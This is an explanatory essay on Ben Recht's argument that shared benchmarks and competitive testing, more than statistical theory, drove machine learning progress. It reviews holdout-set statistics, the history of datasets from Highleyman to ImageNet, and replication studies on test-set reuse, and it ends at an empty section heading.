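# Ben Recht on benchmarks and competitive testing as the engine of machine learning

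## The holdout method and Recht's claim about it

A machine learning benchmark is a shared dataset with a fixed task and test set and an agreed score, which researchers use to compare methods. Many benchmarks have a leaderboard, a public ranking of methods by score. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), benchmarks are now the dominant way to evaluate machine learning models and coordinate research around shared problems.

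Ben Recht is a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who writes the blog arg min and wrote the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) with Moritz Hardt. In both, and in the 2026 book *The Irrational Decision*, Recht argues that the field advanced because researchers shared data and code and tried to beat one another's scores on the same benchmarks. Recht calls this practice competitive testing and argues that statistical theory contributed little.

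### Why a fresh test set gives an honest estimate

In *Benchmarking Culture*, Recht (2026) defines machine learning as prediction from examples. A researcher has examples of X paired with Y, and writes a program that predicts Y from X with as few assumptions as possible beyond the examples. For instance, X might be a small grey image of a handwritten digit, and Y the digit, zero to nine. A team with 60,000 labeled images sets aside 10,000 as the test set and builds its classifier from the other 50,000, the training set. Splitting the data this way is called the holdout method.

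The finished classifier labels the 10,000 unseen images and gets 300 wrong. Its error on this sample, 3 percent, is its empirical risk. The team wants to know the risk, which is the expected error on a new image from the same source. The risk of a predictor f is R[f] = P(f(X) ≠ Y), while the empirical risk on a sample of n images is the number of mistakes divided by n. Nobody can compute the risk directly, because that would require every digit the source could produce.

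The estimate cannot come from the training set. A program that stores all 50,000 training images with their labels and guesses at random on any other image makes no mistakes on the training set and about 9,000 on the test set. Its training error is zero only because its builder fitted it to those images.

The test set is different because the team finished the classifier before anyone consulted the test images. We can therefore treat the classifier as fixed and each test image as a new draw from the source, which the classifier gets wrong with probability R[f]. The average error over 10,000 such draws has an expected value of exactly R[f], so it is an unbiased estimate of R[f]. This is true whether the classifier is a neural network, a rule of thumb or the result of a bug. Hardt and Recht can therefore write that "anything goes" in training, subject only to the computing power available.

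Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, bounds the likely error. The probability that the empirical risk differs from the risk by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With 10,000 images, the measured error is therefore within 1.4 percentage points of the risk in at least 95 of 100 tests, whatever the classifier. For a classifier that errs 3 percent of the time, the typical difference is much smaller, about 0.17 points. The difference shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many images.

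One test set can also evaluate many classifiers. If k classifiers are all fixed in advance, adding up their separate chances of a large gap (the union bound) limits the largest gap to an amount that grows only as √(log k/n). In the example, that limit rises from 1.4 points for one classifier to 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million.

All this holds only if every entrant submits before seeing a score. In practice, researchers look at the score, adjust the model and try again, so later models depend on the test set and the calculation no longer covers them. Hardt and Recht quote a 1973 textbook by Richard Duda and Peter Hart that warned against "training on the testing data", and a later textbook that recommended keeping the test set in a "vault". Practitioners instead put their test sets on the internet for everyone to use, as Hardt recalls in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*,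 where he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Recht's disagreement with statistics starts from the fact that this mistake did so little damage, which later theory and experiments tried to explain.

### The quarrel with statistics

Recht argued on the blog arg min in July 2025 that classical inferential statistics offers no interesting insight into machine learning and has guided it poorly in the past, even though machine learning is statistical prediction. Recht attributed the field's progress mainly to a culture of frictionless reproducibility, the state a field reaches when data sharing, code sharing and competitive challenges are all nearly effortless. The blog had returned to this theme for years.

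Recht uses "classical inferential statistics" fairly narrowly, to mean claims about performance on new data that statisticians derive from the law of large numbers and the union bound. The term includes significance tests and error bars. His argument does not address Bayesian statistics.

The calculation for the 10,000 digits is the kind of statistics Recht complains about, and he grants that splitting data into training and test sets is the part of machine learning that most resembles the classical theory. But he argues that practitioners invented the split and that the theory does not explain why it works. The theory covers models fixed in advance, and the field made its progress with models that people kept revising in response to their scores.

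Recht goes on to conclude that other scientists' fears about p-hacking (trying one analysis after another until something reaches significance) are "wildly overstated", which is harder to accept. Luck has little effect on a benchmark score based on 10,000 test images. In a study of 40 people, the same inequality allows a gap of 21 percentage points, even for a single analysis fixed in advance. Benchmark competitors also have rivals who hold the same data and have every reason to check their results. The reliability of benchmarks is some evidence that repeated testing can be harmless under such conditions, but it is little evidence about small studies that nobody reruns.

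NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, requires authors to fill in a long checklist about their methods. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who favours more reporting of uncertainty, objected that critics of such rules offered no other way to bring claims into line with evidence. Recht answered that open models, open data and open code provide one, because anyone who doubts a result can run the code. Recht would impose no other requirement. Recht also agrees with a commenter on Hullman's blog that systematic errors matter more than sampling errors. In the digits example, if the scanner changes, or if the people who labelled the images confused sevens with ones, the error may shift by far more than 0.17 points, and no error bar computed from the test set will show it.

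The historical part of the thesis is less secure. Recht writes that nothing would have been built had the field followed the classical guidelines, but we can't observe how the field would have developed if it had. The textbook also makes a weaker claim than the blog. Hardt and Recht call growing computing power and data volume a key driving factor, and add that benchmarks provided data and also gave researchers a way to compare results and organize communities. All of that could be true without shared benchmarks being the primary cause of progress.

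### A field with no foundation beyond evaluation

In March 2026 Recht went further, writing that machine learning as a discipline "has no foundation beyond evaluation". Recht meant this as a description of the field, not a recommendation. The reasoning goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that past cases cannot prove what will happen in new ones. Since nobody can prove that a predictor will work on new examples, researchers convince one another by measuring its performance in an agreed way.

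Recht and Deb Raji, who taught a course on evaluation together in 2025, define evaluation as measuring the difference between what people have said they expect of a system and how it performs. Recht thinks this definition leads people to turn evaluation into optimization. To make an evaluation fair and legible to everyone involved, they express it in numbers. To cover many situations, they test on many cases and report the average. Once they have declared the average as the goal, machine learning is "practically optimal by definition". So the field succeeds partly because it is judged by a kind of test that suits it. In one talk, Recht both applauds the honesty of the resulting competition and describes the reduction of evaluation to numbers as a bureaucratic collapse.

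In Recht's account, a successful paper reports that Y is predictable from X by method M, and readers can check this by running M. They can't check a claim that Y is *not* predictable from X in the same way, because it covers every method anyone might ever try, and a high school student can overturn it by changing the rules slightly. (Recht calls the claim impossible to refute, but by his argument it is impossible to establish.) Critics can still show that a particular program made 300 mistakes on a particular test set, but they can't show by testing that the next program will fail too. The field therefore advances through demonstrations, which persuade others only if they can get the data and the code.

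### Donoho's three ingredients

The Stanford statistician David Donoho gives the fullest account of that sharing in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023). He attributes the recent pace of machine learning to three practices that matured together. Researchers share their data, share their code in a form that lets others rerun the whole computation exactly, and take part in challenges. Each challenge has a public dataset, a numerical measure of performance, competitors, and a public leaderboard. The sharing is "frictionless" in a fairly literal sense, because a researcher can fetch each item with a single line of code, without asking permission, and can be running another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it.

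Donoho's argument that a field needs all three goes by leaving each one out:

| Missing practice | What goes wrong | Donoho's example |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | No defined task, so no common number to improve | Exploratory data analysis with published code |
| Code sharing | Others learn who won but cannot build on the winner's work | The Netflix Prize for predicting film ratings |
| Data sharing | No common dataset on which to compare | Clinical research on private patient records |

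The need for challenges is the least obvious of these, and Donoho says he came to it against his own inclinations. A researcher can publish data and code for years without anyone else caring. A single number that others can reproduce and beat gives them a reason to care. People then copy the leading entry, change something, score it and post the result, and the cycle repeats quickly.

Competition without shared code has another weakness, which bears on Recht's impatience with sampling error. Donoho warns that random tweaks can win a close contest by luck. If two digit classifiers make 290 and 300 mistakes, and exactly one of them is right on 100 of the images, then the leader won 55 of those and the rival 45, which is no more surprising than 55 heads in 100 coin tosses. A classical statistician would ask for a significance test, but Donoho relies on the community to take the winning code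 apart and keep what continues to work. Recht's remedy is similar, though Donoho treats the noise as more of a problem.

Donoho wrote the essay against what he calls the "AI Singularity" narrative, in which mysterious powers have emerged inside a few corporate laboratories and may soon threaten everyone. He argues that outsiders see a steady stream of innovations and wrongly infer a hidden power in the machines, when the innovations come from thousands of researchers copying and improving each other's work. If there is a singularity, he says, it is the moment when reproducing a result takes almost no effort. He also argues that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was replaceable, because if another method had won the decisive image recognition contest of 2012, the same investment and competition would have improved that method instead. As evidence, he cites the earlier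 challenges in speech, face and fingerprint recognition, where performance improved for decades under different techniques.

This argument is good on the causes of progress but weaker on its consequences. Progress can be rapid even if its cause is ordinary, and knowing the cause does not settle what the resulting systems can do or whether they are dangerous. Part of the argument also fits poorly with later events. Donoho expected in 2023 that companies could not go on multiplying the cost of training as they had, and that open research would narrow their lead. The companies have kept spending, and by July 2025 Recht was repeating an observation that they were moving toward giving up publication altogether. Laboratories that share neither data nor code with outsiders have continued to produce stronger models, which counts against the claim that all three practices are necessary. A defender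 of Donoho could answer that these companies drew on two decades of open work, and that their own staff share data, code and scores with each other. But if the practices can work well inside a closed company, the case for openness needs some other support.

### Recht's account of the mechanism

The *Harvard Data Science Review* published Donoho's essay in 2024 with sixteen discussions, which Gelman (2024) lists in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity*. Recht describes his discussion, "The Mechanics of Frictionless Reproducibility", as agreeing with Donoho and analyzing the mechanism and its drawbacks.

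Recht explains why the practice works by analogy with distributed optimization, in which many computers search together for the lowest value of one function. Each machine starts from the best point found so far, tries a change and reports back if the value drops. This works without information about the function's overall shape. Donoho's ingredients fit the analogy closely. The function is the error on the shared test set, the machines are research groups, the published code of the leading entry is the best point so far, and the leaderboard broadcasts improvements. Without shared code every group would start from the beginning, and without shared data the groups would be minimizing different functions. The analogy also helps explain why theory could matter so little, since this kind of search needs only a score that roughly indicates which changes are improvements.

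The same picture suggests that researchers who all start from the current leader will try similar methods and neglect others. Donoho similarly observes that researchers favour deep learning partly because its shared code is the most polished, and pass over tree-based methods that may suit ordinary tables of data better. The competition also doesn't reward anything the score omits. Most leaderboards give no place to an entry that does equally well with a tenth of the computation, which Donoho counts among the failings of the current system.

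Recht and Donoho disagree about theory and about how far to generalize. Donoho recalls being shocked, as a mathematical scientist, by a field that did without theorems, but he still asks whether high-dimensional statistics could be rebuilt to account for it. Recht thinks attempts to fit practice into the classical theory have done harm. Donoho promotes the three practices more strongly to other fields and warns that those that resist them will be eclipsed. Recht mostly confines the claim to machine learning, and he considers why competitive testing works so well an open and badly understudied question.

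### Whether other sciences can copy it

Andrew Gelman, a statistician and political scientist at Columbia University, shares much of Donoho's enthusiasm. But in *Hopes and Limitations of Reproducible Statistics and Machine Learning* (2024), his contribution to the *Review*'s discussion, he points out that reproducibility does not guarantee quality, because researchers can be entirely open and still produce findings that fail to replicate. He adds that colleagues in computer science complain of prominent conference papers that nobody can reproduce. He blames incentives, since a laboratory that must announce several breakthroughs a year will be tempted to tune its method to the problem at hand and leave the tuning out of the paper. He also objects to Donoho's suggestion that only projects with all three ingredients are "truly empirical science", since that would disqualify nearly all science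 before this century.

The obstacles Gelman lists are that open data conflicts with privacy and proprietary interests, open code conflicts with commercial aims, and competitions are narrow. As an example of this narrowness, a commenter on his blog who had entered some contests on Kaggle, a company that hosts them, wrote that some organizers hide what the variables mean by labeling them Var1 to Var400. A competitor can still improve the score, but learns nothing about the subject.

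Sciences that aim to explain more than to predict, a contrast Hullman draws on the same blog, face a deeper difficulty. The holdout method works because someone already knows the right answer for every test image. Such answers are seldom available for questions about cause and effect. No hospital can observe the same patient both with and without a drug, so there is no record of the drug's true effect on each patient to hold out. Hardt and Recht themselves write that causal conclusions always need judgments that the data alone cannot verify.

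Donoho offers a partial solution. The statistician Stephen Ruberg and colleagues ran a challenge for drug trials, using artificial data in which they had planted groups of patients who respond differently to treatment. More than 100 competitors tried to find these groups for a first prize of $30,000, and the organizers could score the entries because they knew the right answer. Whether the winning method would find such groups among real patients depends on how closely the artificial patients resemble them, which the leaderboard could not measure.

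## The historical record of shared datasets and competitions

Recht bases his claim about why machine learning advanced largely on history. In their textbook, Hardt and Recht tell that history through a series of shared datasets. The first dates from 1959, almost thirty years before sharing datasets became common.

### Highleyman's characters

Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky, researchers at Bell Labs, wanted to compare methods of character recognition before anyone built a machine to use one. They had fifty people write the 26 capital letters and the ten digits. A scanner turned each of the 1,800 characters into a 12-by-12 grid of black or white dots, which they stored on punch cards.

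They then tried a method by Woody Bledsoe and a colleague, who had reported that it recognized 78.4 percent of hand-printed characters. On the new data it recognized 19.6 percent, as Orr and Kang recount in *AI as a Sport* (2024). Bledsoe thought the figure suspiciously low and asked for the cards, which Highleyman mailed across the country. Bledsoe trained the method on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten, possibly the first use of a train-test split. It recognized about 40 percent, roughly twice what Highleyman had measured and half what Bledsoe had first reported.

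The test set has 360 characters from ten writers. Chao Kong Chow of the Burroughs Corporation used the same split and reached an error rate of 41.7 percent. By 1968 John Munson, Richard Duda and Peter Hart at the Stanford Research Institute had reduced it to 31.7 percent. They took 84 measurements of edges in different parts of each image and fed them to a form of perceptron, an early trainable classifier. Copying the label of the most similar training image gave an error rate of 47.5 percent. People misread 15.7 percent of the characters in an informal test, so the coarse images caused some of the errors.

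The 360 characters came from only ten writers, and a program that misreads one letter by a writer may well misread others. The ten-point gap between Chow and the Stanford team is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the characters were independent draws. In that case, the gap would be nearly three times its standard error, and luck would be an unlikely explanation.

The episode is good evidence that strangers who share data can check and improve each other's work, but poor evidence that a benchmark sets off rapid progress. The training set held 40 examples of each character, though Bledsoe thought 1,000 might be necessary, and decades passed before anyone made a dataset of that size widely available. Recht could fairly answer that this sharing was far from frictionless. Perhaps fewer than twenty copies of the cards went out, all by post, and Highleyman had left the field by 1963.

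### Scores for a sceptical funder

Shared test data returned in the 1980s because DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, wanted to know what it was paying for. For decades it had given large grants to a few elite laboratories with few conditions. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history drawn from interviews, archives and publication data, describes programme managers who judged the work partly by how nervous the presenters looked. Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs had compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline.

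Hardt and Recht credit the DARPA manager Charles Wayne with the idea of a speech recognition competition. Koch and Peterson say that another manager, Allen Sears, proposed it in 1985 and that Wayne organized the first one in 1987. Every team had to transcribe the same unseen recordings and was scored on the share of words it got right. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government body that did not compete, prepared the data. One product of the programme was TIMIT, a speech dataset that first appeared on CD-ROM in 1988. It contains about five hours of speech from 630 speakers, who each read ten sentences, and is already divided into training and test sets.

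The speech researcher Kenneth Church called the programme "glamour-and-deceit-proof", because funders could plot the scores and see whether their money was producing results. Researchers resented it at first, and one compared it to being in first grade again. DARPA tested them twice a year, but before long some of the objectors were testing themselves every hour on data they had set aside, because they could see at once whether a change had helped. Orr and Kang add that some laboratories joined the tests without DARPA money, which suggests that the scores were useful to researchers as well as funders.

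The 1987 contest had two entries. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system built on hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely one sound is to follow another. The statistical model won narrowly, then won decisively a year later against a larger field. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", and a crude count of correct words did more to settle the matter than years of debate. This supports Recht about as well as a single episode can. But hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, and Koch and Peterson attribute their poor reputation mainly to slow computers and scarce digital data. The contest revealed that the statistical approach had become the better one, but the improvement itself came from faster computers and more data.

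The effect of funding is also hard to separate from the effect of the method. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* attributes the spread of benchmarking to DARPA's authority and resources, and DARPA both introduced the scores and resumed the funding.

### From a student's server to Kaggle

The next benchmark began in 1987, when David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, started collecting datasets and putting them on a server from which anyone could copy them. Aha wanted to compare methods that label a case by its nearest neighbours with decision trees, and thought it "ridiculous" that no such service existed. No one required researchers to use the UCI Machine Learning Repository, but they adopted it quickly because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier ones. Since it offered no grants or prizes, its success is better evidence than DARPA's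 programme that researchers wanted common data for its own sake.

By 1995 the repository had opponents. At a workshop that Aha helped to organize, the computer scientist Lorenza Saitta complained that it let people publish dull papers that made a small variation on an existing algorithm and reported a small but statistically significant gain. *Position* (2026) makes a similar complaint, arguing that the field should value ideas above marginal leaderboard gains. It adds that changing the test set or random seed can shift results by more than the reported improvements.

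If the field advances through a search that many groups conduct together, as Recht argues, most steps will be small, and the dull work is necessary. The charge that the gains are noise is more serious than the charge of dullness, because a search that mistakes luck for improvement makes no progress. Only fresh test data can settle whether the gains are real, and researchers later collected some.

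The large set of characters that Bledsoe had wanted arrived in the 1990s. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of digits, which census employees and high school students had written. Yann LeCun, one of its creators, kept a leaderboard on a personal website. These are some of the test errors it listed in February 1999:

| Method | Images as supplied | With straightened digits or added distorted copies |
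|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 12.0% | 8.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| Small neural network (300 hidden units) | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| Support vector machine (best entry) | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| LeNet-5, a neural network designed for images | 0.95% | 0.8% |

Straightening slanted digits halved the nearest-neighbour error, so preparing the images could matter as much as choosing the method. LeNet-5 and the support vector machine, which had much more statistical theory behind it, tied near the top with 80 mistakes in 10,000. A combination of several networks did slightly better, with 70. Nobody could have concluded from these scores that neural networks would take over the field, and the family of methods that includes support vector machines held first place for a while in the early 2000s.

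The Netflix Prize made this kind of contest famous. In October 2006 the company, then a DVD rental service, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own system. It released about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers and held back three million more, half to run the leaderboard and half to choose the winner. Over nearly three years, 5,169 teams made 44,014 submissions.

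The winning entry combined 104 algorithms, and Netflix never put it into service. According to Orr and Kang, its engineers judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the work. Netflix had also started streaming in 2007, so it could now observe what people watched instead of asking them for ratings. The prize shows that a public score can attract a great deal of effort and reduce an error, but the sponsor may no longer need that reduction by the time somebody wins. Two researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, also matched some of the anonymous ratings that Netflix had released to named reviews on a film website. Lawsuits followed, and Netflix cancelled a planned second contest.

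Kaggle, founded in 2010, turned the format into a service. It ran hundreds of competitions for companies and other organizations before Google bought it in 2017. A late-2023 contest on detecting essays written by language models had drawn more than 38,900 entries from 2,516 teams by December. Numbers like these are evidence that organizations and competitors like the format, but not that the contests advanced the science, since a sponsor may want only a good predictor for one dataset.

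### ImageNet and protein folding

Programs in the ImageNet challenge, held every year from 2010 to 2017, had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, including 118 dog breeds. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won in 2012 with a deep neural network known as AlexNet. Its error rate was more than ten percentage points lower than that of any other type of entry. Recht writes in *Benchmarking Culture* that the challenge is why people use neural networks today instead of other methods, though he jokes about being "monocausal".

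People in the field remember it similarly. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says deep learning carried a stigma and might have taken many more years to be accepted without a striking result on a benchmark everyone understood. The dates also fit, since *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats 2013 as the first year of the new paradigm, and Koch and Peterson estimate from publication data that neural network research took off that year while work on the alternatives stayed flat.

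This concerns why researchers adopted neural networks, not why the networks had become so good. Koch and Peterson point out that AlexNet's design was nearly identical to that of a LeNet from 1989. But AlexNet's builders could train it on graphics processors, which let them go from about 10,000 adjustable parameters to 60 million, and they had 1.3 million labelled images. A network of the same family had shared the top of the MNIST leaderboard in 1999 but won over few researchers. The size of AlexNet's lead persuaded people in 2012, and that lead came from computing power and data. The benchmark itself supplied the data. No academic group had ever had so many labelled images, and about 49,000 online workers had labelled the collection from which the contest drew them.

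Donoho holds that deep learning was replaceable. Koch and Peterson disagree, saying that other methods could not exploit graphics processors or huge datasets to the same extent, and they mention parallel trends on other image datasets and in language processing. If they are right, neural networks already had an advantage that some later demonstration would probably have revealed. Recht's claim is then convincing about when the field changed course, but less convincing about whether it would have changed course anyway.

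Recht's other example is protein folding. Every two years since 1994, structural biologists have held a contest to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, did so well at its second attempt that people declared the problem solved, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Recht rightly concludes that competitive testing can produce Nobel Prizes. Without an agreed test, a computing company might have struggled to convince biologists. But the contest had been running for more than twenty years before AlphaFold entered, so its existence can't explain why the breakthrough came when it did. The contest also didn't test understanding of how a protein folds, and Koch and Peterson report that biologists are no closer to that.

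### Computing, data and money

In the decades when benchmarks spread, computers also became faster, data became easier to collect and, after the lean years of the 1980s, funding grew. No comparable field had the same computers, data and money without benchmarks, so nobody can isolate the effect of benchmarks. The history does offer some partial comparisons.

Early AI researchers had money but no common scores. DARPA gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $2.2 million in 1963, and grants of two to three million dollars a year went to a few elite laboratories for the next three decades, but the results disappointed almost everyone. Researchers who used Highleyman's handwritten characters had a common score but little data or computing power, and their results improved for a few years and then stopped improving. The speech programme had money, common scores, data and computing power,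 and it did well. The pattern suggests that scores help people use money and computing power productively, although the early AI researchers also had slower machines and more ambitious aims.

Even with good computers, a well-run contest can fail to produce accurate predictions. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which ended in 2017, hundreds of researchers submitted thousands of models. They used data on 4,242 families, collected up to a child's ninth year, to predict outcomes such as school grades and eviction when the child was fifteen. The winning model hardly beat a simple baseline. Hardt and Recht list the small sample and the missing data (about 73 percent of entries were blank) as possible reasons, and add that lives may be unpredictable over six years.

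By 2021, as Hardt and Recht acknowledge, speech recognition had no major open benchmark that would let outsiders train systems to match those of the large companies, which relied on proprietary data. Yet the companies' systems had become good enough for use on ordinary phones. Public competition on datasets such as TIMIT helped start that progress, but companies could continue it in private.

This evidence suggests that researchers used benchmarks to learn which uses of their growing resources worked. That gives benchmarks a substantial causal role, though a smaller one than Recht claims.

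### What the critics object to

Even the historical critics accept much of this story. Koch and Peterson argue that AI made its most dramatic progress largely because researchers let outsiders choose their tasks and judge their work by narrow scores. They object to the resulting "epistemic monoculture", in which nearly everyone builds ever-larger neural networks. Machine learning papers once commonly plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which gave credit to methods that learned from little data. Tables listing only accuracy have largely replaced those plots. When publication depends on the top score, the safest plan is to alter the leading model slightly, and companies with the most data and computers have good reason to prefer enlarging it. The resulting models are more accurate, but they use more energy and are harder to explain.

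Orr and Kang are more troubled by how casually a dataset becomes a standard. Highleyman called the punch cards an "incomplete" and "temporary" standard and said a formal one ought to be better thought out. Researchers used them as a benchmark anyway. Orr and Kang argue that research communities like this one eventually forget how arbitrary the choice was.

This narrowing is to be expected if benchmarking works like distributed search, as Recht suggests. An arbitrary dataset can still rank methods in the right order, and researchers can test whether it does. The record of winners also counts against the charge of conservatism. Hidden Markov models in 1987 and neural networks in 2012 were both unfashionable when they won, and a committee of experts might well have rejected them. The critics have a stronger case after 2012, since other methods faded and have not had the same investment. But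 nobody knows what those methods would have achieved with it, so the lack of a comparison weakens the critics' claim as well as Recht's.

In 2017, Recht and Ali Rahimi received a prize at NeurIPS for a paper they had published ten years earlier. In their speech, they compared deep learning to alchemy and praised the "rigor police" who had once kept them honest. LeCun replied that preferring methods because theory covers them is like looking for lost keys under the street light. Recht's recent writing on the value of theory is much closer to LeCun's reply than to the speech.

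### The longer history in *The Irrational Decision*

Recht's 2026 book, *The Irrational Decision*, places these datasets in a longer history of people who picked a number and optimized it, with examples from several other settings before Highleyman's scanner. Reboot's review, *How We Became (Ir)rational*, describes one of them, an early attempt to compute the cheapest adequate diet for an American. The answer cost less than $40 a year and consisted of flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and navy beans. Another review, Bultheel (2026), adds that the machine learning chapter starts from Claude Shannon's finding that English text is highly redundant, which makes the next letter or word partly predictable.

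The book also proposes conditions under which the procedure works. According to Kun's (2026) mixed review, the goal must be unambiguous, measurable and stable over time, the people concerned must agree that a mathematical solution is good enough, and someone must be able to state the problem as an optimization. Protein structure prediction meets these conditions well. The Netflix Prize lacked a stable goal, because the company's business changed while teams were still competing. The Fragile Families Challenge had measurable targets and failed anyway, so meeting the conditions does not guarantee success.

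Kun gives another counterexample from his work on compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. Compiler engineers have clear, measurable goals in speed and memory use, but they still rely mostly on rules of thumb, partly because nobody will wait long for a program to compile. His main complaint is that the book blames computers for failures in medicine and public policy that people could have produced with pencil and paper. The complaint applies less to machine learning. Munson, Duda and Hart already had a shared test, a score and a trainable classifier in 1968, and concluded that they needed far more data.

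## Theory and replication experiments on reused test sets

Duda and Hart warned against "training on the testing data" in 1973. In a later textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman advised researchers to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of an analysis, because anyone who keeps picking the model with the lowest test error will underestimate its error on new data. Theorists later worked out how large the underestimate could become, and in 2019 researchers measured it in practice.

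### How much damage reuse could do

Adaptivity arises when earlier scores on a test set influence which model someone tries on it next. For k models fixed in advance and n test examples, the largest gap between risk and empirical risk is at most of order √(log k/n). Adaptivity can raise this to order √(k/n). With 1,000 models and 10,000 test examples, and ignoring constant factors, these bounds are about 0.03 and 0.3. A gap of 0.3 would make a leaderboard useless, since serious entries seldom differ by that much.

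Hardt and Recht show that an attack can produce a gap of the larger order without any learning. Suppose the task is to say whether each of 10,000 digits is odd or even. A competitor submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. Each list gets about 5,000 right, give or take 50, and the competitor discards every list that scores half or less. The 500 or so that remain average about 5,040 right answers. The final entry is a majority vote of these lists on each digit, which combines their slight advantages and gets about 57 percent right. On new digits it would get 50 percent, because the competitor never looked at an image. The 7-point advantage is a little over a fifth of √(k/n), which is about 30 points here. With 10,000 lists the score would rise to about 71 percent.

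In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) simulated this attack on a contest with 12,000 hidden labels, 4,000 of which determined the public leaderboard. Their simulated leaderboard showed scores to five decimal places, as Kaggle's did. The attacker's public score kept improving with more submissions, while the error on the other 8,000 labels stayed at about one half.

No strategy can overfit the test set much more than this attack does. A test set of n examples can return only n + 1 different scores, so a competitor with a fixed strategy has at most n + 1 possible second models, (n + 1)² possible third models, and so on. In principle one could list all of these before seeing the test set, so the calculation for models fixed in advance applies to the whole list. With at most about (n + 1)^k entries, the limit is of order √(k log(n + 1)/n). For 1,000 submissions on 10,000 digits the limit is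 almost 1, which guarantees practically nothing because no error rate exceeds 1.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The natural check is to collect new test data and run old models on it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten categories. Researchers had been tuning models on both for almost ten years.

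For CIFAR-10, the team drew 2,000 new images from the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and two graduate students played the part of the original paid labellers. For ImageNet, they gathered candidates from the photo site Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and hired online workers to check the labels under nearly the same instructions. They kept 10,000 images, ten for each category. Then they tested 66 ImageNet models and more than 30 CIFAR-10 models, including some that predate deep learning. These are some of the accuracies:

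| Benchmark and model | Original test set | New test set | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG network | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (no deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

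Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line predicts the new accuracy well from the old one:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7 points
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

Sampling error accounts for about one point either way. The rest must come from test-set overfitting (improvement on a reused test set that does not carry over to fresh data from the same source) or from a difference between the old and new images. One model's score is not enough to tell these causes apart, so Recht and colleagues compared many models. They found that each point gained on the original test set corresponded to a gain of 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images. If overfitting were the cause, the gains should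 have shrunk on the new images, because the later models had benefited from more years of tuning on the same test images and their scores should have been the most inflated.

This is strong evidence against the worst kind of overfitting, though it doesn't rule out milder kinds. Recht and colleagues concede that reuse might have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would not change the slope. The difficulty of the images can also affect the slope. In a simple model they offer as an illustration, each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images in a test set follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The classifier's accuracy is then Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Harder images lower every classifier's accuracy but don't change the ranking, and they can produce a slope above 1 even if there is no overfitting.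 Some overfitting could therefore have made the line less steep than it would otherwise have been.

### Why the new images were harder

Recht and colleagues tried to match the difficulty of the original ImageNet images. They measured each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its category, and chose new images with the same spread of frequencies as the old ones. They also built two easier test sets from the same candidates. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the matched set and by 3.2 points on images that at least 70 percent of workers had picked, but rose by 2.1 points on the most frequently picked images. The team had checked the labels in all three sets, so the choice among correctly labelled photographs moved average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the range across all the neural networks they tested that improved on AlexNet.

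Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the measured frequency was a noisy estimate. Poor images are common among raw Flickr results, so a high frequency there is often luck. ImageNet's photographs had already passed such a filter, so their high frequencies were more often accurate. Matching images by measured frequency therefore paired ImageNet photographs with slightly worse ones. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to taking coins from a fair pile and a two-headed pile and flipping each one ten times. A few fair coins will land heads every time and seem to match the two-headed ones, and only new flips can tell them apart.

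Engstrom and colleagues therefore showed each image to 40 new workers. These workers picked the original images 85.2 percent of the time and the new ones 80.7 percent. The first study had found the new images slightly easier (73 percent against 71). After correcting for the bias, the team estimates that only 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the 11.7-point fall remain unexplained.

This objection weakens the claim that models lose 11 to 14 points on a faithful copy of ImageNet. But it supports Recht's position on test set reuse, because overfitting could then account for much less of the drop. Even if overfitting caused all of the remaining 3.6 points, a decade of competition would have inflated ImageNet scores by far less than the attack allows.

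### The lost digits and the Kaggle contests

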